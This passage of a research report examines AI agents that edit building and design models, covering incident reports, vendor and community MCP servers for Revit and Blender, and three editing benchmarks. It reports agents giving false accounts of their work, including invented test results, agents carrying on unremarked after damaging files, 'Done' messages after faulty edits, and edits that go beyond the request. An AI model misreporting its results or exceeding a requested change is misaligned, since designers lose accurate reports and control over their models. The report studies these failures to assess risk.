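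In all, the harness contributed to 218 reports, the model to 168 and the user to 105. I would not conclude much from this order. Most of the reports come from pages for software complaints, and the 83 weaknesses are by definition flaws that had not yet caused harm, both of which increase the harness's share. Zhong and colleagues also gathered the reports to guide the design of their filesystem, YoloFS, which holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, so they had reason to look for faults that such a design could fix.

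### Loud accidents and quiet ones

The four news stories are all about deletion, but the larger collection of 207 incidents and exploits is more varied: 44% involved writing to files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets such as passwords. Agents replaced working code with placeholders, cut files to zero length or overwrote real data with generated data. Overwriting real data closely resembles silent damage in a building model, since the file still opens.

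Agents were poor at noticing the harm. The agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the reports that describe its reaction, and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in another 11%. It recognised the damage and apologised in only 21%, as it did in the July case. An agent's closing message that all went well is therefore little evidence that an edit left the designer's model undamaged.

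Users seem to do much better at noticing harm. In the reports that make it clear, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. The true share of unnoticed damage could be far higher than 8%, because somebody has to notice damage before reporting it. Security researchers reported the cases that users never noticed, which typically involved stolen credentials. An ordinary user who never found out that an agent had altered a file could not have reported it, and collecting more public reports would not reveal how often this happens.

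The reports also don't show how often accidents happen. Coding agents have millions of users, and nobody knows how many sessions the 158 confirmed incidents came from or how many accidents went unpublished. The total would be about 1,580 if people report one accident in ten, or 158,000 if they report one in a thousand. A report can establish that a failure happens and how, such as through a token in the wrong file, a live address in place of a test one, or a deletion that followed a link. Measuring the rate requires controlled tests or logs that include sessions without accidents.

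### Why engineering accidents would rarely appear

Public evidence is even more limited for building models. Zhong and colleagues studied coding agents' effects on files, but when an agent moves the wrong wall and Revit saves the model, the only effect on the file system is an ordinary save. Kuklev's defect records do cover Revit, but they come from the developer of one product and describe software faults without following the consequences for a building project.

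This is little reassurance, because architecture firms have reasons to keep accidents quiet. Programmers often post about their disasters, and the makers of coding agents run public pages where they can report them. An architecture firm that loses a week's work or sends out a wrong fire schedule has to consider its client, its insurer and perhaps a confidentiality clause. In the television case, the loss became public because it delayed a premiere. The first account of the cause came from anonymous sources, and the people involved still disagree about whether an agent was there.

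Quiet errors can also go unrecorded as agent accidents because the link to the agent may be gone by the time somebody finds them. A door with no fire rating looks the same whether an agent removed the value or a colleague never entered it. If too little carpet arrives for the clinic, the project team will probably look for a measuring mistake.

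## What current design software lets an agent do

Accidents with building models rarely become public, but software makers publish what their agent connections can do, and a few architects and resellers have described trying them. These documents show which parts of a model an agent can reach and who could stop it, but they contain little information on how often the agent's edits go wrong.

### Autodesk's public server for Revit

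Autodesk released a test version of its own MCP server for Revit in April 2026 (BIM Chapters, *Revit MCP Public Server Tech Preview now available for Revit 2027*, 2026). Brumm (2026) explained Autodesk's thinking in June in *Introducing the Revit Public MCP Server*. Designers install the server as a separate add-on to Revit 2027, and it works with any AI client that can start an MCP server on the same computer.

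The server has seven typed tools. Three of them read data. One lists the running copies of Revit and the document open in each, one searches for elements, and one returns an element's data. Another three change only what the designer sees, by selecting elements, zooming to them or opening a view. The seventh exports views as images or PDFs, and schedules as CSV files, which a spreadsheet can open.

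Suppose a designer asks which doors on Level 2 have no fire rating. The agent looks up the process ID of the Revit session that has the project open. It searches that project for doors on Level 2, reads their fire ratings, and selects the doors with no value. The designer fills in the ratings by hand. Requiring the agent to give the process ID should prevent a query from going to another open project by accident, though the agent can still pick the wrong ID.

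Brumm describes the read-only limit as intentional. Autodesk wanted fast queries and accurate results before offering more. It plans to put the tools that create and change elements into a separate write server, so that users can control what an agent may do to a model.

That write server seems to have been released since, at least as an experiment. CAD Forum's *Revit 2027 MCP Server*, a download page run by the Autodesk reseller Arkance, lists a "Read/Write/Experimental" version dated 10 September 2026. The entry doesn't describe the tools, and a reseller's listing is weaker evidence than an Autodesk announcement. Still, a firm that approved the Revit server because it was read-only should check which version its designers have installed.

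### What a read-only connection can still do

The export tool writes files to whatever path it receives. An agent could export a door schedule into the project folder with the same name as the one the contractor uses. Brumm does not explain what happens if a file with that name already exists. If the tool overwrites it, the Revit model does not change, but the contractor has the wrong schedule.

The server can pass the language model every parameter of an element, along with the coordinates of its bounding box, the smallest box that encloses the element. In BIMsmith's *Revit 2027*, a trial by a company that distributes building-product data, Claude read the bounding boxes of 15 rooms and used them to draw a floor plan to scale, with room names and areas. A firm that has promised a client not to send drawings to outside services could therefore break that promise by sending only this data.

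In another of BIMsmith's tests, Claude saved a report on escape routes as a Word file. None of Autodesk's seven tools can write a Word file, so Claude must have used some other tool. A read-only Revit server therefore does not stop an agent from writing files, because the client may give the agent other ways to do so.

An agent can also give wrong advice based on what it reads. The five stairs in a classroom building each had two flights of 13 risers with a landing between them. Claude reported each stair as a single flight of 26 risers, above the maximum of 19 that it cited. It withdrew the finding once the tester mentioned the landings, but a designer who didn't know the building might have started redesigning the stairs.

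Some readers of the BIMsmith article doubted that BIMsmith had used Autodesk's official server, because they could find no public instructions for connecting to it. Brumm's description partly supports them, since it presents the official server as a separate add-on, while BIMsmith wrote that there was nothing to install separately. The floor plan and the stair error are still relevant because the official server returns the same kind of data.

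### The Assistant inside Revit

Revit 2027 also has the Autodesk Assistant, a chat panel that can edit the model. Autodesk's *Revit Public MCP Server (Tech Preview)* lists bulk parameter changes among the things MCP tools can do inside the Assistant. In *Take your Revit projects to the next level*, the reseller Arkance asked the Assistant to renumber a project's rooms by floor and position, and it worked through all 98.

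Peng had much less success with it. The Assistant could make schedules and tag rooms, but it could not change anything that already existed, and it failed to rename a schedule it had just created. The two trials may have used different versions. Peng also wanted harder edits than renumbering a room, such as changing its walls. *Dynamo 4.2 in Revit 2027.3* (Pierson, 2026) reports that the Assistant could create and modify elements by September 2026, so Peng's result is probably out of date.

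Pierson also shows the Assistant using Dynamo, a visual programming tool inside Revit in which users connect ready-made steps, called nodes, into a graph. Asked for a cube with sliders, the Assistant searched for suitable nodes, placed and connected them, and ran the graph. Dynamo was in automatic mode, so the result appeared immediately. This is harmless for a cube, but a graph that sets fire ratings would also write them to the model without anyone pressing "Run".

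A Dynamo node can also contain a Python script that calls the Revit API. When Pierson asked how to collect all the walls in a model, the Assistant suggested such a script as one of two methods. If the Assistant can also write and run these nodes, Autodesk's own product gives an agent a way to run arbitrary code.

*What's New in Revit 2027.1* (Escalante, 2026) describes how Autodesk has made the Assistant easier to track. Since that version, Revit has recorded in its journal when each MCP tool started, whether it finished and any errors. The Undo menu marks the resulting changes with an "AI" prefix, and a Stop button interrupts the Assistant. The journal and Undo labels could help a team find out later whether an agent made a particular edit.

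Escalante calls the activity "fully traceable", which seems too strong. The journal is a log on the designer's own computer, so a colleague who opens the shared model does not receive it. The three items Escalante lists also omit the old and new values of whatever changed. If the Assistant made an edit like the clinic's wall move, the journal would record that the tool finished without errors.

The Assistant's chat history goes to the cloud, where Autodesk links it to the user's account. Autodesk promises not to train language models on it.

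### Blender's official server

Blender's developers offer a server that runs whatever Python the language model writes, inside the designer's Blender session. They warn that it does so "without any guards in place" to stop the code from deleting data or sending it elsewhere. They recommend using a computer with no sensitive information or a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that keeps the code away from the real one.

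Bonsai, a free add-on, edits IFC building models inside Blender, so code that runs in Blender can change a model that is open in Bonsai. A virtual machine would protect the designer's other files, but not that model.

The developers' own examples include two small mistakes. In one, they asked a model to find objects with too many polygons for their size in the picture. It correctly picked out a coat but reported 37,000 polygons, about half the true number. It had counted only the effects that show in the editing window, and the developers point out that another effect doubles the coat's polygon count.

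In the other example, the model was asked to correct typing errors in names. It changed "GRP-rocks" to "GRP-pebbles" because the scene contained pebbles and no rocks. "Rocks" is not a typing error, so the change went beyond the request, but the developers list it among the results without comment. Other Blender files link to a group by its name, so renaming it could break those links.

Under another prompt, the model should suggest better names and apply them "if approved". Only that phrase requires the designer's approval. The server has no guards, so the model could rename everything before the designer approves.

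### Community servers for Revit

Independent developers gave agents write access to Revit before Autodesk did. Fab Academy's *MCP Revit* (2026) compares eight ways to connect an agent to Revit as of May 2026, five of them free community servers. The comparison started from a list Claude supplied, so its maturity ratings deserve some caution.

*Revit MCP*, a community project, lets an agent send generated code to Revit, with a warning that this may fail and works better for simple, clearly specified jobs. Its maintainers archived the original project on 26 February 2026, according to Conare's *RevitMCPBridge2026 MCP Server*. That page promotes a replacement with "full read-write access" and more than 705 commands. An office that built its routines on the original would have to switch or rely on unmaintained code.

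BIMLOGIQ Copilot, another add-in, writes new code in Revit for each request. BIM Pure tested it and found it best for repetitive work such as tagging and creating views. In one task, the result lacked the required 100 mm clearance from the nearest perpendicular wall. A user who is happy with a result can save the task as a command, and later runs reuse its code. A designer can then check one fixed piece of code rather than a new version each time.

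Other developers have tried to make write access safer. Bimwright's *rvt-mcp* offers 32 tools and can run a list of commands as one group. If an agent renames 40 views and the 31st command fails, Revit reverses the first 30. If all 40 succeed but the designer dislikes the names, one press of Ctrl+Z restores the old ones. The tools for running arbitrary code, modifying elements and deleting elements are off until the user enables them.

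According to Bimwright, its read-only switch removes the tools for creating, modifying and deleting elements. The tools that create views and place them on sheets belong to a different set, which is on by default. By that description, a "read-only" agent could still add drawings to a sheet. Bimwright's promise that "nothing leaves your machine" is true of the server itself, but if the designer connects it to Claude, the tool results go to Anthropic.

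RevitPy's *AI & MCP Server* describes a Python toolkit with three safety modes: read-only, cautious and full access. Cautious mode, the default, can require confirmation for listed kinds of tool, but the list starts empty, so the toolkit requires no confirmation unless a developer adds to it. Read-only mode blocks tools labelled "modify". Developers label their own tools, so this mode won't block an editing tool that a developer has mislabelled "analyze".

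The toolkit's preview shows which tool the agent is about to use, the values it will pass and whether the call needs confirmation. For a wall move, it would show the wall's identifier and the distance, but not which rooms would end up with the wrong area. The undo feature records up to 50 operations, but undoing one only returns its record. Other code then has to write the old value back into Revit.

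RevitPy can also run without Revit, and its built-in tools then return placeholder data. This mock mode lets a developer test the connection without risking a real model, but if somebody forgets to attach Revit, the agent could report on walls that do not exist.

### AutoCAD, Fusion, Rhino and 3ds Max

Autodesk's *Building for Agentic AI* (2026) announced test versions of several servers on the same day in April, and these gave agents different levels of access. The server for Fusion, Autodesk's mechanical design program, could create and modify 3D geometry, while the one for Revit could only inspect a model. The announcement doesn't explain the difference. The reason may be that a Revit model is often shared by a whole team and has many more links between objects, but this is a guess.

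In AutoCAD 2027, Autodesk's Assistant can now check a drawing against a standards file, select objects that match a description, and answer questions about layers and blocks. Autodesk warns that the results may be inaccurate.

Third parties have connected agents to other programs. Beier (2026), in *Max Ultra MCP puts AI agents inside 3ds Max*, describes a server that gives agents access to live scenes in 3ds Max, a 3D modelling program, and to its scripting language, MaxScript. Claude Marketplaces' *AEC Model Bridge* describes a single connection to Revit, the modelling program Rhino and the IfcOpenShell library. Through such a connection, one request could change a façade in Rhino and the walls behind it in Revit. Undoing the change in Revit would not undo the change in Rhino. Dotson (2026), in *Neural Concept launches MCP to help AI agents operate commercial CAD tools*, reports that the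 company Neural Concept launched an MCP server for commercial CAD (computer-aided design) software in October 2026.

### How often agents choose free code

In Kuklev's log, free-form C# made up 74.0% of 407 tool calls, or about 301. The log is better evidence of which tools agents use than the feature lists above, which do not record usage.

The figure counts calls, which can differ greatly in how much they do. One might read the height of a door, while another might create 60 floors. Kuklev does not report how many of the 301 calls changed a model, how many failed, or how many people were using the product.

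The share of free code also depends on which tools a product offers. Autodesk's public Revit server has no tool for free code, so its share would be 0%. A server whose only tool runs code would show 100%, even if its users asked for the same work. The share in Kuklev's product may fall as he adds typed operations. Still, the figure shows that free code was the usual route in one working Revit product.

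### Peng's trial of Claude with pyRevit

Peng, an architectural designer at Leuterio Thomas Architects & Engineers, has published an account of using Claude with write access, in which it handled simple, repetitive work well. From plain instructions, Claude created walls, windows, ceilings, new floor and wall types, and floor plans. It also created worksets and put elements into the right ones. Ceilings were the clearest success. When Peng asked for a ceiling in every room on a level, Claude made them correctly and faster than Peng could by hand.

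Stairs were much harder because their width, direction, treads, risers and landings all depend on one another, and the annotations have to be in the right place on the sheet. Claude could get one of these right in isolation, but not all of them together in the way the firm documents stairs. Peng had more success after splitting the job into smaller "skills", which are saved instructions that Claude reuses in later sessions.

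Peng also gave Claude the drawings of the Farnsworth House, a simple glass house by Mies van der Rohe, and asked for a model. Peng had to correct a wrong assumption Claude made about the terrace, and the result was recognisable but not good enough to deliver. Working in a fixed order, starting with grids and levels, gave more accurate results, but they were still not usable.

Peng was still comparing the time and token cost (AI companies charge by the token) with manual modelling and had no figures to report. The account also omits the number of attempts and errors, and describes no check for unrequested changes elsewhere in the model. The "correct" ceilings may well have been correct in every respect, but the trial was not designed to find damage that produces no error or warning.

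Claude wrote part of its own installation guide, and Peng found that it could carry out the programming steps once it had access to the files. Designers who do not program can therefore set up the connection, but they are also the least able to read the code that Claude then runs on their models.

### Should agents be able to write at all?

Autodesk's case for waiting is based on trust. Autodesk's *Shaping the Future of Your Agentic AI Partner* (2025) named privacy and safety with third-party MCP servers as a difficulty for the industry before the company had released its own server for Revit. Brumm similarly notes that users of the many community servers have to decide which developers to trust. A faulty editing tool from Autodesk could damage models at thousands of firms, whereas a mistake in a hobby project affects a few people. It makes sense to get searching right first, because an agent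 that identifies the wrong wall will then edit it.

The argument may be correct, but Autodesk has a commercial interest in it. It advertises its own servers as having built-in permissions and data safeguards, and it gains if firms distrust the alternatives.

Peng argues that read-only access saves too little work, because architects have to deliver models and drawings, and an agent that only answers questions leaves the modelling to them. Peng called schedules and tags "a small dent". BIMsmith partly disagrees, and found read-only access useful for early checks of building codes and solar panels. Neither has published measured times, so nobody can yet say how much work write access saves or how much of that saving is lost to checking the results.

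I think Peng's move to pyRevit is the hardest fact to reconcile with the case for caution. The official tools could not edit geometry, so Peng turned to a connection with no limits on what it could edit. If many designers do the same, a read-only official server protects only those who were content with reading. Brumm recommends running Autodesk's server alongside community ones, and an agent connected to both can do whatever the less restricted one allows.

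A separate write server with typed tools would give such designers a safer alternative, but only if it covers most of what they need. If it handles walls and doors but not stairs, they will probably keep a code-execution tool connected.

The table compares the products that their developers or users describe in the most detail. "Left to the client" means that any prompt before a tool call has to come from the AI client.

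| Product | Access to the model | Undo | Approval | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autodesk's public Revit server | Reads; exports files | No model edits to undo | Left to the client | Runs on the designer's computer |
| Autodesk Assistant in Revit | Creates and modifies elements; runs Dynamo graphs | Undo menu marks AI changes | Stop button during a run | Works in the live Revit session |
| Blender's server | Any Python code | No safeguard described | No safeguard described | None built in; developers advise a virtual machine |
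| Bimwright's server | Typed tools; free code off by default | One step for a group of commands | Left to the client | Works in the live Revit session |
| RevitPy | Typed tools; developers can add more | Record of up to 50 operations | Optional; no tools selected at first | Mock mode without Revit |
| Peng's set-up with pyRevit | Anything the Revit API allows | Not covered in the trial | Not covered in the trial | Works in the live Revit session |

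## Benchmark tests of agents that edit building models

Neither the vendors' documents nor Peng's trial gives an error rate. Researchers measure one by giving an agent many editing tasks and grading each result with software. Three such benchmarks appeared in 2026. In all three, agents edit IFC files with Python code and the IfcOpenShell library, so the results are only indirect evidence about Revit.

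An earlier test, *DrafterBench* (Li, Dong and Shao, 2025), gave six language models 1,920 revision tasks for PDF drawings, such as deleting the lines inside a marked box. It graded the operations that each model called instead of the finished drawing, because extra operations can leave no visible trace. Models lost marks for operations that nobody had requested. OpenAI's o1 scored highest, with 79.9 out of 100. A PDF does not record which door belongs to which wall, so the test could not show how an edit affects such links.

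### BIM-Edit: marks for matching a finished model

Nithyanantham and colleagues published the BIM-Edit benchmark in June 2026. Its 324 tasks are split equally among creating, changing and deleting elements such as walls, doors, floor slabs and rooms. Half of the tasks use realistic houses, and half use small scenes that average 21 elements.

Each edit comes in three wordings. A request to shorten a wall by 2.1 m may give the wall's identifier, describe it as the wall on the right after entering a room through a certain door, or call it the wall that borders only two named rooms. A person prepared the correct result of every edit by hand. The scoring software compares the agent's changes with the changes in that target file and produces three marks between 0 and 1, for geometry (G), semantics (M) and topology (T). The final score S is their average:

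```
S = (G + M + T) / 3

G = exp(−5 · d / D)
M = average of (c + a) / 2 over the edited objects
T = 0.3 · F(objects) + 0.7 · F(relations)
```

For geometry, the software spreads points over the surfaces of the edited objects in both files and measures how far each point is from the nearest point in the other file. The score depends on the median distance relative to the diagonal of a box around all the points. For a wall 4 m long and 3 m high, the diagonal is about 5 m. If the wall is 2 cm from its correct position, it scores 98% for geometry, and at 30 cm it still scores roughly 75%.

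For semantics, c is 1 if an object has the right class (door rather than window, for example) and 0 otherwise, while a is the share of relevant properties that match. For topology, F is the F1 score, which reaches 1 only if the agent makes every change in the target file and no others. Relations count for more than objects here because they determine whether a new or changed element is properly part of the building.

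A task counts as fully solved if all three marks reach 98%.

| Model | Average score | Geometry | Semantics | Topology | Fully solved | Finished without a runtime failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 49.5 | 68.9 | 41.8 | 37.8 | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.6 | 59.2 | 35.9 | 47.8 | 3.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.3 | 55.9 | 33.9 | 46.2 | 1.9% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 43.9 | 50.1 | 38.7 | 43.0 | 1.2% | 99.4% |
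| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43.2 | 51.0 | 34.8 | 43.9 | 2.2% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 39.8 | 45.2 | 38.8 | 35.4 | 0.6% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.5 | 44.9 | 29.9 | 37.8 | 0.9% | 85.2% |

The runtime failure rates and the numbers of fully solved tasks in the last two columns are almost unrelated. GPT-5.4 Mini finished all 324 runs without a runtime failure but fully solved only two tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus failed at runtime on nearly a quarter of its tasks and fully solved 11, the most of any model. Runtime failures include using up the limit of 20 tool calls, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 did on 46% of tasks. When an agent reached that limit, the software still graded whatever the agent had saved.

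The agents were better at editing shapes than properties and links. Larger buildings were not much harder than small scenes, probably because the agents searched the files with code instead of reading them whole. Tasks that used indirect descriptions instead of identifiers had similar average scores but were fully solved less often. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, fully solved four of the 108 tasks that gave identifiers and none of the other 216.

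An average of 45 can include credit for parts of an element that were correct before the edit. When a task changes an existing element, the software compares the element's final state with the target, and an untouched wall may already have the right class and most of the right properties. Zhang and colleagues report that in one wall task, GPT-5.4 Pro left the building model unchanged and received 0.81.

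### Success messages after failed edits

Nithyanantham and colleagues present four runs in detail, chosen to cover the range of scores. In one, GPT-5.4 Pro had to make a wall 0.24 m thick. It changed the thickness of a wall's material layer from 0.175 to 0.24 m, but it also changed a dimension of the wall's outline, almost certainly its length, from 4.45 to 0.24 m.

GPT-5.4 Pro's closing message began with "Done" and described both changes. A designer who read the whole message might have questioned the wall's reported original thickness of 4.45 m, but "Done" alone gave no reason to check. The run scored 0.70, with full marks for topology.

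In another run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to move a window and its opening 1 m in the positive y direction. It moved the opening, confirmed that the window's position relative to the opening was unchanged, and reported that the operation was complete with all relationships preserved. It scored zero on all three marks because the window was not in the same position as in the target file.

Nithyanantham and colleagues say the new coordinates do match the request. Claude and the person who made the target may therefore have used different y axes, since an IFC file can give an opening's position relative to its wall instead of the building. Claude's check could not have caught this, because the window moves with its opening in any direction and its position relative to the opening never changes.

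### BIBIMBAP: strong on creation, weak on deletion

*BIBIMBAP* has 100 tasks, of which 45 edit a model, with 15 each for creation, update and deletion. The other 55 ask for information, such as the net area of three walls. Each editing task has its own test script, which does not need a target file. For a new door, the script tests whether the door exists, has the right position and size, and leaves the model's integrity intact. The integrity tests check whether elements have the required links to each other, whether any elements clash, and whether other elements stayed unchanged. A task's score is the share of its criteria that the result meets.

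Zhang and colleagues later ran two newer models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on the same tasks, and also gave the models a set of ready-made editing functions.

| Model | Overall | Create | Read | Update | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.2% | 81.1% | 47.3% | 61.5% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.3% | 56.0% | 22.4% | 50.4% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.8% | 45.6% | 20.6% | 46.7% | 37.8% |
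| GPT-5 Mini | 25.0% | 31.2% | 10.9% | 55.5% | 43.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.9% | 91.7% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.5% | 76.7% | 41.8% | 73.3% | 13.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in the original test, with 81.1% on creation but only 18.9% on deletion. Integrity was the hardest criterion for all six models. *BIBIMBAP* attributes many failed deletions to what the agent left behind, such as the opening for a deleted door.

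Leftover parts alone cannot explain Claude's average score of 18.9% on deletions. The benchmark scores each deletion on two criteria, whether the object is gone and whether the building model has kept its integrity. An agent that removes the right door but leaves its opening behind still scores 50%, so an average of 18.9% means Claude removed the right object in at most 38% of its attempts.

Some low scores may come from ambiguous requests. Zhang and colleagues showed a practitioner two results for a request to remove the wall that touched two others. Two walls fitted the description, and the practitioner accepted both results, although one had scored 0.5 and the other zero. There were only 15 deletion tasks, so each is worth almost seven points. GPT-5 Mini's lead over Claude on deletion is therefore weak evidence that it deletes more reliably.

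In BIM-Edit, creation was the hardest operation. Four of the AI models it tested averaged 26% on creation and 57% on updates. The order of difficulty differs in *BIBIMBAP* because most of its creation tasks involve simple elements with stated dimensions, and it awards marks for each criterion separately. BIM-Edit also requires a new element to match the links in the target file.

An agent can also get the right answer by guessing. GPT-5.4 had to identify the door that a visitor would see as the entrance. It searched the door data for a keyword that would indicate the entrance, found none and chose the first door, which happened to be correct. In a live file, the same method would pick the wrong door in most buildings.

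### IfcEditBench: four checks and no target file

Zhang and colleagues built IfcEditBench, a set of 1,990 tasks, from the 13 real projects described earlier. Each task has a specification that the agent never sees. It lists the elements the request is about, the elements that may change, the requested change, and the dependent elements, each with its own rule. Any result that satisfies the specification passes, regardless of how the agent produced it. Before accepting a task, the researchers confirmed that a scripted correct solution passed all the checks and that a deliberately wrong one failed.

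The validity check compares the edited file with the original and fails the edit if it introduced a schema error. Errors already in the original do not count. Every element the agent touched must also still produce a 3D shape.

The intent check tests whether the agent made the requested change. A moved wall must end up within 20 mm of the requested position, and a new door must be within 30 mm of the requested width and height. If the request was a question, the check compares the agent's answer with the correct one.

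The dependency check applies the rule for each dependent element. An opening must move as far as its wall, a room must meet the new wall face, and a joined wall must stay joined. The check tests only the result, so an opening that moves automatically with its wall passes.

Preservation requires everything else to stay unchanged. The software compares the two files and collects every product that the agent added, removed or modified. In IFC, products include walls, doors, openings, rooms and storeys. Call this set C. Call the set of added and removed links L. The set A contains everything that was allowed to change, which means the targets, the other permitted elements, the dependent elements and any new elements that the task asks for. The preservation mark p is then:

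```
p = 1  if  C \ A = ∅
       and every link (x, y) in L has x ∈ A or y ∈ A
p = 0  otherwise
```

Under the first condition, no product outside A may change. Under the second, the agent may add or remove a link only if at least one of its ends is in A.

In the clinic from the earlier example, A would contain the moved wall, any walls joined to it, its opening and door, and the two rooms. If the code edited a profile that the moved wall shares with a wall upstairs, the upstairs wall would be in C but not in A, so p would be 0. If the code deleted the record showing that another wall borders the clinic's office, no product would have changed, but the second condition would fail. If the code deleted the link between the moved wall and the waiting room, p would still be 1 because both ends are in A, so the dependency check has to catch that mistake.

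An edit achieves strict success only if it passes all four checks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that passed each check. All the models had the same editing functions. Zhang and colleagues trained the models in the last two rows for this work.

| Model | All four checks | Validity | Intent | Dependency | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.1 | 97.8 | 19.5 | 56.7 | 97.7 |
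| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.4 | 98.8 | 65.6 | 80.9 | 95.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.1 | 96.0 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 96.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.0 | 96.5 | 77.5 | 90.3 | 93.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.0 | 99.4 | 91.8 | 95.7 | 96.4 |
| Trained Qwen3.5-9B | 86.8 | 99.1 | 87.4 | 95.6 | 98.0 |
| Trained Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8 | 98.8 | 92.5 | 98.0 | 97.5 |

At least 96% of each AI model's results were valid, even for the one that succeeded on only 16.1% of tasks. A firm that checked agents' edits only for new schema errors would therefore accept most of the wrong ones. A high preservation rate can also mislead, because an unchanged file passes. The untrained Qwen3.5-9B passed the preservation check on 97.7% of tasks, partly because it changed nothing on 70.3% of them.

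### Edits that other elements depend on

Zhang and colleagues sort the tasks into four tiers. Tier 0 covers questions that require no edit and changes to one element's properties. Tier 1 includes most tasks that create or delete elements, as well as moving a wall with its doors and windows. In tier 2, the rooms beside a moved wall must follow it, as in the clinic. In tier 3, walls joined to the moved wall must stay joined too.

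| Model | Tier 0 (281 tasks) | Tier 1 (1,509) | Tier 2 (100) | Tier 3 (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.5% | 60.6% | 25.0% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.8% | 62.0% | 13.0% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.4% | 68.2% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.5% | 89.3% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Trained Qwen3.5-9B | 89.0% | 86.5% | 82.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained Qwen3.5-27B | 93.6% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 99.0% |

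DeepSeek-V4-Flash handled 86% of the simple (tier 1) tasks but only 13% of those that required moving a wall and adjusting the rooms to match. Tier 1 contains three quarters of the tasks, so the overall scores reflect little of this drop.

The requests are also more detailed than a designer's would be. A tier 2 request specifies that the openings, doors and windows must move with the wall and that the rooms and their boundaries must follow the new wall face. It ends with "Do not change anything else." A designer would more likely type "move this wall 300 mm" and expect the agent to handle the related changes. An agent that fails with the detailed request would probably do no better with the short one.

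### What training added

To train the two Qwen models, Zhang and colleagues first had Kimi K3 solve tasks in artificial buildings, guided by a long set of written procedures. They kept only solutions that passed all four checks, and trained the smaller models to imitate 19,141 of them. The smaller models then attempted tasks themselves, and reinforcement learning rewarded only the attempts that passed all four checks.

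Training the 9B model to imitate a teacher model raised its strict success rate from 16.1% to 79.2%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 86.8%. The same two steps raised the 27B model's rate from 59.4% to 88.3% and then to 91.8%, above the teacher's 88.0%. Both models are small by current standards, so an architecture firm could run either one on its own machines and keep its project data there.

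The researchers also trained a version of the 9B model with a reward that left out the checks on dependent elements and preservation. It scored 82.0%, almost five points lower than the version rewarded on all four checks. On *BIBIMBAP* it scored about three points higher, but the uncertainty is too large to tell the two versions apart.

Showing the trained 9B model the four verdicts after each step barely changed its success rate, which was 87.3% with the verdicts and 86.8% without. A bare pass or fail may not help much because it does not show which element is wrong.

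The same templates produced the training and test tasks, so the test buildings were new to the trained models but the types of task were not. Nobody has tested how well the models handle types of edit that the templates do not include.

### One practitioner's review

The 21 edits that the practitioner judged were all made by the trained 9B model. The practitioner rejected 10 of the 11 that had failed the checks and accepted 9 of the 10 that had passed. The other edit that had passed was for a request to add a door in "the wall on your right-hand side" after entering a room. The practitioner thought the agent had chosen the wall on the wrong side of the route.

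In a second exercise, the practitioner compared 20 pairs of results from the two older benchmarks without knowing which model had produced each result. The practitioner preferred the trained 9B model's result in ten pairs and the other result in two, found both acceptable in seven, and left one unanswered because its request contained a malformed coordinate. In half of the pairs, the other result came from an earlier version of the 9B model.

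### Why one test gives 3.4% and another 91.8%

The best model on BIM-Edit fully solved 3.4% of the tasks, while the best on IfcEditBench solved 91.8%. Most of this gap comes from differences between the tests. Gemma 4 31B, without special training, fully solved 0.9% of the tasks in BIM-Edit and 68.0% of those in IfcEditBench.

Different marking rules explain part of this. BIM-Edit gives full marks only when the result matches its target file, while IfcEditBench accepts any result that meets the specification.

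BIM-Edit's scoring may also make deletion tasks impossible to solve fully. Nithyanantham and colleagues write that a correct deletion earns full marks for semantics. But their scoring program is not public, and when Zhang and colleagues tried to rebuild it, the version that best fitted the published scores gave a correct deletion zero. They also list a room deletion by GPT-5.4 Pro that the practitioner accepted but that officially scored 0.67, the average of two full marks and a zero. The rebuilt program matches many individual scores poorly, so this is only a suspicion. If it is right, no model could fully solve any of the 108 deletion tasks, but Qwen 3.6 Plus would still have solved only 5% of the other 216.

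The agents also had different tools. In BIM-Edit they wrote all their editing code with IfcOpenShell, while in IfcEditBench they could also call 28 helper functions, such as one that lengthens a wall at one end and another that lists an element's links. These helpers do not seem to account for most of the gap. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged only 41.6 on BIM-Edit with them, within the range of the models that lacked them, though the comparison is rough because it uses the rebuilt scoring program. *IFC Copilot*, an open-source framework that combines predefined IFC tools with generated code, reports up to 86% accuracy with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT 5.4, but that figure comes from a separate evaluation and does not show how much the tools contributed.

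Training accounts for the rest of the gap, raising Qwen3.5-27B from 59.4% to 91.8%, but it helps much less outside IfcEditBench. The trained model averages 56.9 on BIM-Edit, up from 35.3. On deletions, it succeeds in 97.3% of IfcEditBench tasks but scores only 30.0% on *BIBIMBAP*. An architect can't infer from either deletion score how likely the next deletion in the office's own building model is to be right.

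### Fifty edits in a row

For a live file, the preservation rate is probably the most useful number in these tests because it covers parts of the building that nobody was looking at. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each passed preservation on 96.4% of tasks, so each changed something it should not have in the other 3.6%. A designer may ask for dozens of edits in a week, so unwanted changes could add up even at that rate.

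If each edit independently has a 3.6% chance of damaging something, the chance that 50 edits are all clean is 0.964^50, or about 16%. The chance that at least one does damage is therefore 84%, and the average number of damaging edits is 1.8.

| Model | Preservation failures per task | At least one in 10 edits | At least one in 50 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3.5-9B | 2.0% | 18% | 64% |
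| Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.6% | 31% | 84% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.0% | 52% | 97% |

An agent would need a failure rate of about 0.1% per edit to keep the chance of at least one failure in 50 edits below 5%. None of the tested models comes near that rate.

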